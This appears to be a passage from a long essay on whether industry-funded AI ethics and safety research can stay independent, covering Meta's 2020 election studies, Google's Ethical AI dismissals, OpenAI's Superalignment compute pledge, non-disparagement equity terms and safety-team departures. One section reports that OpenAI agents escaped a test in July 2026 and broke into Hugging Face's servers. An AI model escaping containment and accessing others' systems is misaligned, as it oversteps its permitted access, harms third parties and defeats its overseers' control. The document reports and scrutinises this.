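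1. Researchers submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and what they will do to reduce those risks.
2. The institute reviews the proposals for merit and picks the ones it would like to fund.
3. A panel of professors from different fields reads the statements for those projects, comments on them and may ask the researchers for more.
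4. The researchers get the money only after they have completed this process.

Other funders also ask about a project's effects on society, but usually as part of the competition for funding. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". Applicants have little incentive to mention harms, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), because funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit. At Stanford the panel responds after the scientific competition is over, so applicants should risk less by being open about harms.

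The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse of the results by others, and whether the data were representative. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, all were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

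These answers are encouraging, but changed designs would be stronger evidence. With only 26 answers, the true share who felt some influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. A researcher might also count a reworded paragraph as influence, and people who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite about the process. Everyone would do it again, but this could mean either that the review is useful or that it requires very little of researchers. The people who designed the scheme also evaluated it, with support from the institute whose grants it reviewed.

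A better test would compare each project's plans before and after review, then check a year or two later whether the researchers had done what they promised. Better still, a funder could randomly assign some projects to the full review and others to a written statement alone, and have outsiders judge the designs without knowing which process each project went through.

Bernstein and colleagues were already considering expansion into bioengineering, sustainability and other fields when they published these results.

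### Whether to build it at all

Critics worry that schemes like these turn political questions into design tasks. Anne Gerdes, a Danish scholar of AI ethics, argued in *The tech industry hijacking of the AI ethics research agenda and why we should reclaim it* (2022) that companies heavily influence what AI ethicists study. She thought ethicists had made this worse by framing their questions to suit engineers, which supports the industry's assumption that social problems have technical solutions.

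In an example from Herzog and colleagues, research on how to use self-driving cars accountably could displace the question of whether anyone needs them. They connect this to ethics washing, the use of ethics to improve a reputation without changing conduct. In their account, an ethicist may do honest work on a project that its sponsors would have pursued whatever the ethicist concluded.

Something similar may have happened at the Partnership on AI, which Facebook helped to found. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) recounts criticism by Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, who said the group's recommendations consistently suited its corporate members. He thought the group had reduced political questions about criminal justice to technical ones.

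The Stanford results give this objection some support. Researchers can deal with most of the panel's common concerns by collecting better data or consulting more people, and carry on with the project. Similarly, in my skin cancer example, better images would improve the software but would not settle whether a hospital should spend its money on more dermatologists instead.

Defenders of early review can answer that design decisions also hurt people, and that they are easiest to change before anyone has written the code or hired the staff. This is a good but limited reply. If the 58% figure reflects even a few real changes, the review probably did more for the people those projects affect than a critical article published after the software was in use.

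Early review could also help with the larger question of whether the work should be done, since refusing a grant is much easier than withdrawing a finished product. But Stanford's panel sees a project only after the institute has decided it would like to fund it. A panel would have a better chance to raise that question if it met before the scientific review, or if it could recommend spending the money on another approach to the same problem.

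Herzog and colleagues doubt that university managers will fix any of this, because the partnerships bring in money. They want academics to agree among themselves which collaborations are unacceptable, so that anyone who refuses one knows that others will refuse it too. Such an agreement would be hard to sustain. In one of their examples, based on a real case, a law professor declined to be the ethics adviser on a surveillance project and explained her objections. Months later she learned that the project had won its grant with her listed as its ethics adviser. She wrote to the funding agency and got no reply.

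## Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics

The contract for Facebook's gift to Munich stayed secret, and the company reportedly kept a say over who ran the institute. In 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta a year later, accepted much stricter terms for a study of how its platforms affected the US presidential election. Seventeen outside academics worked unpaid, registered their analyses in advance and had final say over the text. An independent observer attended the meetings. Meta gave up any right to block a finding, but it still owned the platforms and the data.

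### The half of the users who were missing

The academics came from Social Science One, the data-sharing programme hosted by Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. The programme began working with Facebook in 2018 to study social media's effect on democracy. Because of legal and technical problems, its members had waited almost two years for a dataset, which turned out to be faulty. Facebook also decided to alter the data to protect users' privacy, which made the data less detailed and could have added biases.

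Then the company admitted to a serious error. According to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*, Facebook had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political affiliation, who made up almost half of its users in the country. At least 110 researchers already had the flawed data, and they had to re-examine their work once the corrected version arrived. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the error differently, as the loss of nearly half of the users whose politics Facebook *had* identified.)

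If the missing half of the data covered people without visible political leanings, Americans on Facebook would look more political than they are, and probably more divided. That would have made Facebook look worse, which is one reason to believe the error was an accident.

### The terms of the 2020 study

Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. Meta's researchers worked with them and appear as co-authors. The company paid for the study, but the academics refused any money for themselves. Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence".

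The refusal covered this project only. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) discloses that nine of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker, had some other tie to Meta. The possible ties included consulting work, grants, fees and Meta stock, but the disclosure does not list which academic had which.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe the other terms in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan, the text and decisions about the data. Meta could not block any result, but it could object to a paper on privacy or legal grounds. Executives outside the research team were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication.

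The academics also preregistered their analyses. For one experiment, Allcott and colleagues filed their plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began switching off participants' accounts. The plan listed the main outcomes, the subgroups, the equation, the test for statistical significance and the layout of the key tables. Once such a plan is public, readers can tell if researchers drop an outcome that embarrasses the funder.

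The last safeguard was the observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose job was to say publicly whether Meta had captured the project. He joined in June 2020, watched about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews.

### What the experiments found

The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, two years later than planned. Three reported experiments that ran for three months around the election. Meta showed invitations to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. They were unusually heavy users, and those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

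| Experiment | What Meta changed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed (Facebook and Instagram) | The newest posts came first, instead of those the algorithm chose | On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half | Not significant |
| No reshares (Facebook) | Reshared posts disappeared from the feed | Less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources | Not significant |
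| Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook) | Posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics moved down the feed | Like-minded sources supplied 36% of posts instead of 54% | Not measurable |

In the third experiment, Nyhan and colleagues followed 23,377 people. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while those in the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including how extreme people's views were, whether they believed false claims, and affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

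Nyhan and colleagues gave several possible reasons. News and politics each made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, and few people change their minds in the middle of a presidential election. For ethical reasons, the experiment reduced like-minded content rather than increased it, and an increase might have had a larger effect. The experiment also could not detect any effect Facebook had already had on people's views in earlier years.

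The fourth paper, an observational study of 208 million US users, was less favorable to Meta. It found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news. The gap was wider in what appeared in users' feeds than in what they could have seen, and wider still in what they clicked on or shared.

### Wagner's two verdicts

In his report in *Science*, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but said the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained both conclusions in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

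The first verdict has held up fairly well. Later papers from the project included results unfavorable to Meta. In one, people who left Facebook before the election reported feeling slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another). Meta might have blocked a paper like this if it had kept a veto.

The second verdict rests on the decisions that Meta made or influenced before there were any findings to veto.

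Meta already knew the academics. Social Science One's founders, Gary King and Nate Persily, recommended Stroud and Tucker to the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then recruited fellow members of Social Science One. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had vetted these people in advance. Some of them, however, were longtime critics of the company.

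Meta also limited what the academics could test. Wagner says they controlled the research design, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Meta had to approve every experiment. Both accounts can be true if the academics chose freely among the designs Meta would allow. Some of them wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused. It let them only remove or reorder parts of the existing product, so they could not find out whether a better one was possible.

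Meta and the academics jointly decided the order of the papers, with Meta guiding the decision. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order also had an innocent reason, since experiments were quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But the team could have started with a paper broadly describing what people saw on Facebook, which its lead author, an assistant professor, needed for a tenure case.

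The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran it. Researchers who want raw data from a social media company usually become temporary employees, but these academics had ruled that out to stay financially independent of Meta, which made them rely more on its staff.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, an academic expressed regret that the data was missing, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether the refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding. But he and several of the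 academics told *Columbia Journalism Review* that Meta had supplied nearly all the data they requested.

Meta could also publicise the results however it liked. Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He said the experiments added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner answered that no serious scholar had claimed they did. Clegg quoted Wagner's summary of the findings but left out his view that the project was not a model to follow. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but it waited after the academics objected.

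### Sixty-three emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out a problem with the chronological feed experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook, meant to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud and similar material. These changes altered the ordinary feed, which the control group saw. The paper reporting the experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, did not mention them.

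Guess and his co-authors reported that the algorithm showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. Bagchi and colleagues used the links dataset Facebook had released through Social Science One, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that a considerable part of the algorithm's advantage may have come from the emergency measures.

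A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. The experiment ran for 91 days, and the drop began on day 41. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24% from then on and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithm would have shown people about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than the 41% less found in the study published in *Science*.

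This is only an estimate, because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and his co-authors, and Meta has not published the timing of most of the measures. A later paper from the project found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

The measures' effect on the polarisation results is harder to judge. If they made the control group less polarised, they could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed over Facebook's normal algorithm, an error in Meta's favour. Another of the project's experiments suggests that any such effect was small. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in people's exposure to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation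 had no measurable effect on their attitudes, so a 24% cut over seven weeks probably didn't do much either. But UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that this experiment also ran on feeds Meta had already cleaned up, and removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

The chronological feed paper had warned from the start that its results might have been different if the study had compared the usual algorithm with some other way of ranking posts. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, report that the study's researchers later acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected the results. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial, "Context matters in social media", which made much the same point, according to a news report excerpted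 in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

A warning about other alternatives to the usual algorithm is much weaker than a disclosure that the usual algorithm itself changed during the experiment. Omitting that disclosure was a failure, whoever was responsible.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further, calling the measures secret and comparing them to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. "Secret" is too strong, since Bagchi and colleagues could cite a newspaper report and a congressional inquiry that discussed such changes. The comparison also suggests that Meta acted because of the study, though the election gave it an obvious reason to act. But it describes the effect on the measurements well enough, since that effect doesn't depend on Meta's motive.

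Preregistration could not have caught this, because it binds the researchers to their plan but does not stop the company from changing the product they are measuring. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was under study could improve its behaviour for a few months. A simple remedy would be to require the company to give the researchers and the journal a dated log of every change to the feed during an experiment.

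Preregistration does not address another of the critics' complaints. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, an answer to one of the project's academics, objects to researchers relying on the platform's own classifiers and categories. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used Facebook's software to classify users as liberal or conservative. They published checks on how well the software worked, but outsiders could not rebuild it.

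### A voting result just short of the threshold

The largest dispute about statistics concerns an experiment published in 2024, in which Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

One of the outcomes was voting. A vote for Donald Trump counted as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1, and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026. That is the drop one would see if 13 in every 1,000 participants had switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 in every 1,000 had stayed at home instead of voting for Trump. (Allcott and colleagues give these as shares of Trump voters, but on their scale they must be shares of all participants.)

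The estimated effect of leaving Facebook on the vote had a p-value of 0.015. If leaving made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5% of the time. Most papers would call that significant, but Allcott and colleagues had 16 main results to test, eight for each platform. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold is about 56%. The researchers had therefore committed in advance to using the q-value, which adjusts for the number of tests. It was 0.076, above their threshold of 0.05, so the official result was that Facebook had no significant effect on the vote.

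Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this with Meta's research on the benefits of its platforms. A study of well-being by Meta researchers used a significance threshold of 0.1, and studies reporting that Facebook raises voter turnout used the usual 0.05. The Trump result would have counted as statistically significant under either threshold.

The academics were right to follow the rule they had fixed before they had any data. Changing it afterwards to keep an interesting result would have been much worse. They also reported the estimate in the abstract and wrote that it was "large enough to be meaningful in a close election". Participants' opinion of Trump barely changed, which was another reason to doubt the estimate. From that change alone, Allcott and colleagues would have expected a drop in the vote measure less than a third as large as the one they estimated.

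Applying a stricter test to harms than to benefits will make a product look better, even if every study is sound. The benefit studies and the election study had different authors, so this difference may not have been deliberate. The fairest reading of the voting result is that Facebook may have helped Trump a little, but this experiment could not settle the question.

Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after adjustment. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that affective polarisation has risen by about 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978. The estimated effect of a few weeks without Facebook is thus equal to about a year and a half of the national increase. The true effect could easily be zero, or twice as large, so the lack of a significant result does not show that Facebook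 does not polarise people.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Researchers would normally settle such doubts by repeating the experiment. Only Meta can do that, and even Meta can't recreate Facebook as it was in 2020. The political scientist Kevin Munger argued in 2019 that field experiments have limited value if nobody can repeat them and the conditions change quickly. Bagchi and colleagues thought the dispute over the 63 measures vividly illustrated his point.

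Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, calls the project the pinnacle of social science research on social media. But he complains that its precise estimates of the effects of particular changes at a particular time are hard to turn into general knowledge about what social media does to society. For instance, a three-month reduction in like-minded posts is only one of many things people might mean by an end to echo chambers.

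One of the experiments can no longer be repeated in the United States. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues relied on Meta's outside fact-checkers to identify untrustworthy sources, and Meta ended that programme there in April 2025. UTS reports that, according to the researchers, the intervention "is no longer possible" and exposure to falsehoods could now rise considerably. Meta could therefore cite the 2026 paper to argue that misinformation is rare on its platforms, even though the paper describes a system that the company has since ended.

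Meta agreed to place data from the study, with names removed, in an archive at the University of Michigan. University researchers can apply to use the data to study elections or verify the papers. This helps catch errors in the analysis but doesn't make up for measures missing from the data. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote, the links dataset used to find the problem with the control group had not been updated since 2022.

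The study would also be hard to repeat in other countries under the same rules. Wagner pointed out that the academics could afford to refuse Meta's money because their universities could pay for research assistants and a public relations firm. Scholars in poorer countries often could not afford to, even though some of those countries have more fragile democracies.

### A later project with the Center for Open Science

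Meta's later project on teenagers' well-being, with the non-profit Center for Open Science, uses a stronger form of preregistration called a registered report. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they have results. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, so a company can't count on a disappointing result going unpublished.

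This protection works only if nobody has already seen the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a company holding the data can run the analysis privately first and then decide whether to invite outsiders to submit a plan. They do not claim that Meta did this. But a journal would find it very hard to detect, and by promising to publish, the journal would give the company's chosen question the authority of peer review.

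The older project, Meta's 2020 election study, was better protected in this respect. Meta's researchers might have guessed that an experiment would find little, but they could not look up the answer because the election had not happened yet.

A registered plan also does not lift the project's ban on requesting the specific content that teenagers saw. Meta has studied that content internally and found that material close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

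Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying risks to society, whether or not the company wants to cooperate. The process has started slowly. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and have rejected or delayed applications without a clear explanation.

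## Critics and safety researchers employed by Google and OpenAI

The academics in Meta's 2020 election study refused to become temporary employees of the company. Many critics and safety researchers, by contrast, have joined AI developers. They get the closest view of unreleased systems and the best chance to change them, but their employer has power over their pay, computers, papers and sometimes most of their savings.

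### Google's nine-day council

Google appointed outside advisers before its dispute with its own ethicists. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people who were due to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

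More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

The council would probably have had little influence anyway, because Google had picked its members and given them no power over products. Google's employees had more influence on the company than the council did, at least during that week.

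### The language model paper

Google already employed people to find faults in AI. Margaret Mitchell, who joined in 2016, founded its Ethical AI team and recruited Timnit Gebru to lead it with her in 2018. Gebru was known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT that tested commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. One of the products was Microsoft's, and Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when the study came out, so a company can sometimes tolerate this kind of work.

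In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google was already using one in its search engine. The researchers argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that the training texts were too numerous to check for abuse and bias, and that readers would trust fluent text from a system that did not understand it.

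In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She had left the company by 2 December, and she and Google disagree about how she left.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal approval only a day before it was due, although Google needed two weeks to approve it. He said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and Google accepted her resignation.

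Gebru said Google fired her. She had offered to remove her name if the company explained its decision, and otherwise to agree on a leaving date after her holiday. Instead, Google immediately cut off her access, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities.

Dean's objections to the paper may have had some merit, but they don't explain Google's response. If authors have missed relevant research, a reviewer normally asks them to add it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. It is harder to settle whether Gebru resigned. Her conditions mentioned leaving, but Google chose the date and refused to discuss them.

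Mitchell then used software to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. She may well have broken a rule, but an employee who wants to document mistreatment usually has to use her employer's records, and the employer decides what counts as confidential.

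The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and noted that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. Google had not stopped it, partly because Bender and one of her students did not work there and could publish without permission. Outside co-authors are an underrated independence safeguard for company researchers. (The dispute also made the paper far more famous than it would otherwise have been.)

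### Reviewing "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a stage that year to its review of research. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing "sensitive topics", such as analysing faces or emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges.

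The review probably had more effect on which projects researchers began than on the wording of papers. An author who has to change a paragraph can complain to a reporter, but a researcher who picks an easier subject to avoid extra meetings has nothing to complain about, so nobody outside will hear of it.

### Twenty percent of what?

Researchers who test ways of controlling AI systems need many expensive chips, so an AI company can limit their work by restricting their access to chips, without censoring what they write. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seemed to rule this out in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike.

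In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The genome project also set aside a percentage, but of each year's budget. OpenAI's percentage applied only to the compute it had secured by one date, so the amount would stay fixed while the company grew.

The wording also doesn't specify how fast the company would provide the computing power. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody had explained whether the company meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

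If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and its capacity had doubled every year, it would have had 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over four years, or 1,500 unit-years in all. If the promise meant 20 units a year, alignment research would have received 80 unit-years, or 5.3% of the total. If it meant 5 units a year, alignment research would have received 20 unit-years, or 1.3%. On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while using almost all of its computing power for something else.

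Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said that it never came close to getting even that much in the company's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

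Most of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined other board members in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case the dispute over Altman's firing cannot fully explain the problem.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It might have pointed out that it had promised the computing power for work on a problem, not to one team, and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". It also had until July 2027 to keep the promise. These are fair readings of the text, but under them no outsider could have shown in the first three years that the company had broken its promise.

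Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company needed to do more on safety as its models improved. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. That view of research is defensible, but it differed from what OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

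### Equity in exchange for silence

Kahn's sources would not give their names. They were afraid of losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they earned gradually. Departing employees who refused to sign an agreement with a clause against criticising the company would lose equity they had already earned. If they signed and then criticised OpenAI or admitted that the clause existed, the company could take the equity back. The ban on mentioning the clause may have done the most harm to outsiders, who could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the contract or simply had no criticism to make.

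Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance and forecasting, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

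This was a real improvement, brought about by one well-documented news story. But OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality rules, and employees usually need confidential information to show that a company is careless.

### Limits on what researchers could publish

In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish.

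Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, made a milder version of the same complaint when he left in October. He thought the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). He also thought he could warn people more effectively from a non-profit, because people often dismiss such warnings "as hype when they come from industry". Brundage was on good enough terms with Altman to get his comments on a draft of the farewell post, so a grudge is an unlikely explanation.

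In December 2025, Wired reported a similar dispute at OpenAI. It said that at least two members of the economic research team had quit, and that people close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that OpenAI should research hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had broadened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

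The Greek Courier's *Morning Overview* (2025) gives the critics' explanation that a company with a major investor and many business customers has strong reasons to present AI as a benefit. OpenAI does have these reasons, but it would have them whether or not anyone had held back a paper. A list of the team's unfinished and unpublished studies would be stronger evidence, but only OpenAI could supply it.

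Kwon's position is also more reasonable than it may sound. Most people would want a company to act if it found that its product was destroying jobs. The trouble starts if the company lets researchers publish a problem only once it has a solution to sell.

### What became of the safety and mission teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since Superalignment ended. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

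In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in another restructuring. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

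A reorganisation does not prove neglect, since safety staff who work beside the people training a model can find problems earlier. This was the argument for embedded ethics at Munich. But if the same executive is responsible for research progress and for safety, that executive may settle disagreements between the two without anyone else hearing of them. Each reorganisation also breaks up a group that had agreed on which questions to study.

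Staff who objected to particular decisions were leaving too. In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* also reports that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive after she opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

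David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. He wrote in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

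### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week of the incident.

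OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

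OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the three researchers' dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say what the three had shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about handling information, and safety researchers can break them like anyone else. But OpenAI's explanation is much like the one Google gave for dismissing Mitchell, and in both cases the employer kept the evidence to itself. An investigator employed by neither side could have settled the dispute.

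The dismissals may discourage others even if OpenAI was right. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their departure had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Researchers whose job involves talking to outside investigators will now be unsure how much they can share, so it will be safest for them to say less.

### Scholars who joined the labs

Ethicists, philosophers and governance scholars have continued to take jobs at AI companies despite departures like these. Many have gone to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which develops the Claude models. Leike moved there within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

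The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, for Anthropic in late 2025. He explained in an essay that he thought companies like Anthropic were building something with a serious chance of destroying humanity's future, and that he hoped to help by working on Claude's character.

Anthropic hired three more scholars in March 2026. Matt Botvinick, a Yale Law School fellow and former research director at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist, took leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change the economy. The third was Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier.

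Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move raises a different problem, because he had been overseeing Anthropic. A former California Supreme Court judge, he ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute, and co-led a group that studied frontier AI for the state of California. In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises it on risk. Anthropic (2026) said at the time that trustees have no financial stake in the company.

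On 4 August, Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had been a trustee for less than seven months. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the trust and that it would choose a successor in its normal way.

Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, and he may be very good at his new job. But a trustee who might later want a senior post has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and the rule against holding a financial stake doesn't address that. Making trustees wait a year or two before taking a job at the company would address it with little downside.

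The people hired also differ in how easily they could leave. Korinek has a university post to return to, so he can risk annoying his employer. Someone who has given up a permanent job and depends on unsold shares has much more to lose. Rivalry between companies also makes leaving easier, since Leike and Hitzig both criticised OpenAI and soon found work at a competitor. But it protects only critics whom another AI company wants to hire, and a competitor has little reason to object to criticism of OpenAI.

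### What the Anthropic Institute promises

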